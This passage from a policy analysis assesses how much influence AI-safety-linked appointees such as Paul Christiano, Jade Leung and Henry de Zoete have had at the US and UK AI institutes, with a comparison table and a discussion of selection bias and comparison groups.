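The direction of policy is mixed for Christiano too. Before 2024 he started a project to test developers' models from outside, so he evidently wanted such tests, and the government now runs them for more companies than it did under Biden. But the administration has moved away from safety as a stated aim. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* presented the new centre as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". NIST later removed "safety" from the name of its consortium of about 280 companies, universities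 and other organisations, though the group kept a team on chemical and biological security, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

Christiano's recent views can't be used as a record of what he asked for earlier. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he "now" believed there was a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control over AI in the very near term, and that the industry was not on track to reduce it enough. In November, speaking as a private citizen, he told Patel that AI companies should pause work on better algorithms until they could protect their models and research from theft. The American government has not required such a pause, but this would count as a defeat for him only if he had asked for one while he was in a position to advise on it. The word "now" suggests that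 his view had changed.

### Five profiles side by side

The table adds three people whose cases appear in earlier sections. De Zoete's row covers his current post as AISI's director.

| Person | Hiring reason | Decision rights | Budget control | Survival | Traceable outputs | Direction of policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jade Leung | Scarce skill likely | Proposed and ran research at AISI; advice only in Downing Street | Unknown | Person yes, under three Prime Ministers; adviser post promised a successor | AISI's tests, own share unknown | Mixed |
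| Paul Christiano | Scarce skill likely | Designed and ran tests; no approval | Unknown | Person yes, under two presidents; original post unknown | Institute's tests and guidance, own share unknown | Mixed |
| Collin Burns | Scarce skill possible | Unknown | Unknown | Person no; post, unit and programme yes | None known in four days | No change attributable to him |
| Henry de Zoete | Unknown | Manages AISI; no approval of policy | Unknown | Person yes, returned under a rival party | Letter used by the Prime Minister, changed decision not shown | Towards, own share unknown |
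| Ben Buchanan | Scarce skill likely, with a personal tie | Advice; anything more unknown | Unknown | Person no; executive order no; chip controls loosened, then largely restored | Role in the order and the controls reported, drafts not public | Mixed |

Every entry in the budget column is "unknown", perhaps because journalists rarely ask who can approve spending. A delegation letter that let Leung or de Zoete commit several million pounds would be evidence of formal power, and an analyst could use it to find grants that one of them had approved. The letter would be weaker evidence of influence if AISI's accounting officer had already decided what the money was for.

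The most important missing entry for Burns is the reason he was hired. If the Commerce Department had a shortlist of people who could test models and who had no link to Anthropic, choosing him anyway would suggest that it wanted something besides his testing skill. Knowing what powers he held would add little, because he had no time to use them.

The output entries for de Zoete and Buchanan depend on drafts that are not public. If a provision of the 2023 order first appeared in a text by Buchanan, and other officials had planned something different, his entry would become "changed a decision". The order's later revocation would still count against survival, but it wouldn't cancel the influence he had while the order was in force.

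### Who never gets a sheet

All five people attracted press coverage, so they are not a random sample. VentureBeat wrote about Christiano before he had done anything in government, so his results there did not affect his selection as a case. De Zoete's letter, by contrast, became well known because the Prime Minister read it aloud. Someone who collects cases like de Zoete's will find influence in most of them, because they were picked for their visible effects.

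An invented example shows how large the error can be. Of 100 appointees, 50 have ties to the risk network and 50 do not, and 20 per cent of each group has influence. Among those with ties, reporters cover eight of the ten who have influence and eight of the 40 who do not. Half of the appointees with ties in the news archive therefore have influence, two and a half times the true rate. If reporters ignore the appointees without ties, the archive also has no comparison group.

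A fair test also needs appointees without ties to the risk network, coded on the same sheet. The U.S. Commerce Department's press release announcing Christiano's appointment named four other people, who could form part of this comparison group. One of them, Adam Russell, became chief vision officer, responsible for shaping the institute's vision and strategy. He had a doctorate in social anthropology and more than a decade in government, mostly running research programmes for the defence and intelligence agencies. On paper he was better placed than Christiano to decide the institute's purpose, yet his appointment drew far less attention. If his sheet turned out much like Christiano's, the risk network would not be needed to explain either result.

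In Britain, Clifford and Leung held the same advisory post in succession, which allows a closer comparison. An analyst would code Clifford's ties by the same rules, list what Downing Street did on AI under each adviser, and look for changes that began when one replaced the other. The change of Prime Minister in July 2026 complicates the comparison, so it works better when limited to the period under Starmer.

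Rejected candidates are harder to find but more informative, because they show what would have happened to the person, and sometimes to the post, if the choice had gone the other way. The best cases are close contests between a candidate with ties and one without. Suppose researchers find 40 such contests, and the candidate with ties won 20. If 12 of the 20 units that appointed the candidate with ties later tested models for loss of human control, compared with nine of the 20 that narrowly chose the other candidate, the difference is 15 percentage points. The margin of error is about 31 points either way, so the result would fit a large effect or none.

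AISI and CAISI have had fewer than 40 senior posts between them, so a study of this size would have to include other departments and other countries. It would also need the interview panels' scores, which governments rarely publish. A department could give researchers the scores with candidates' names removed, along with a code for each candidate's ties and a record of what the unit did over the next two years.
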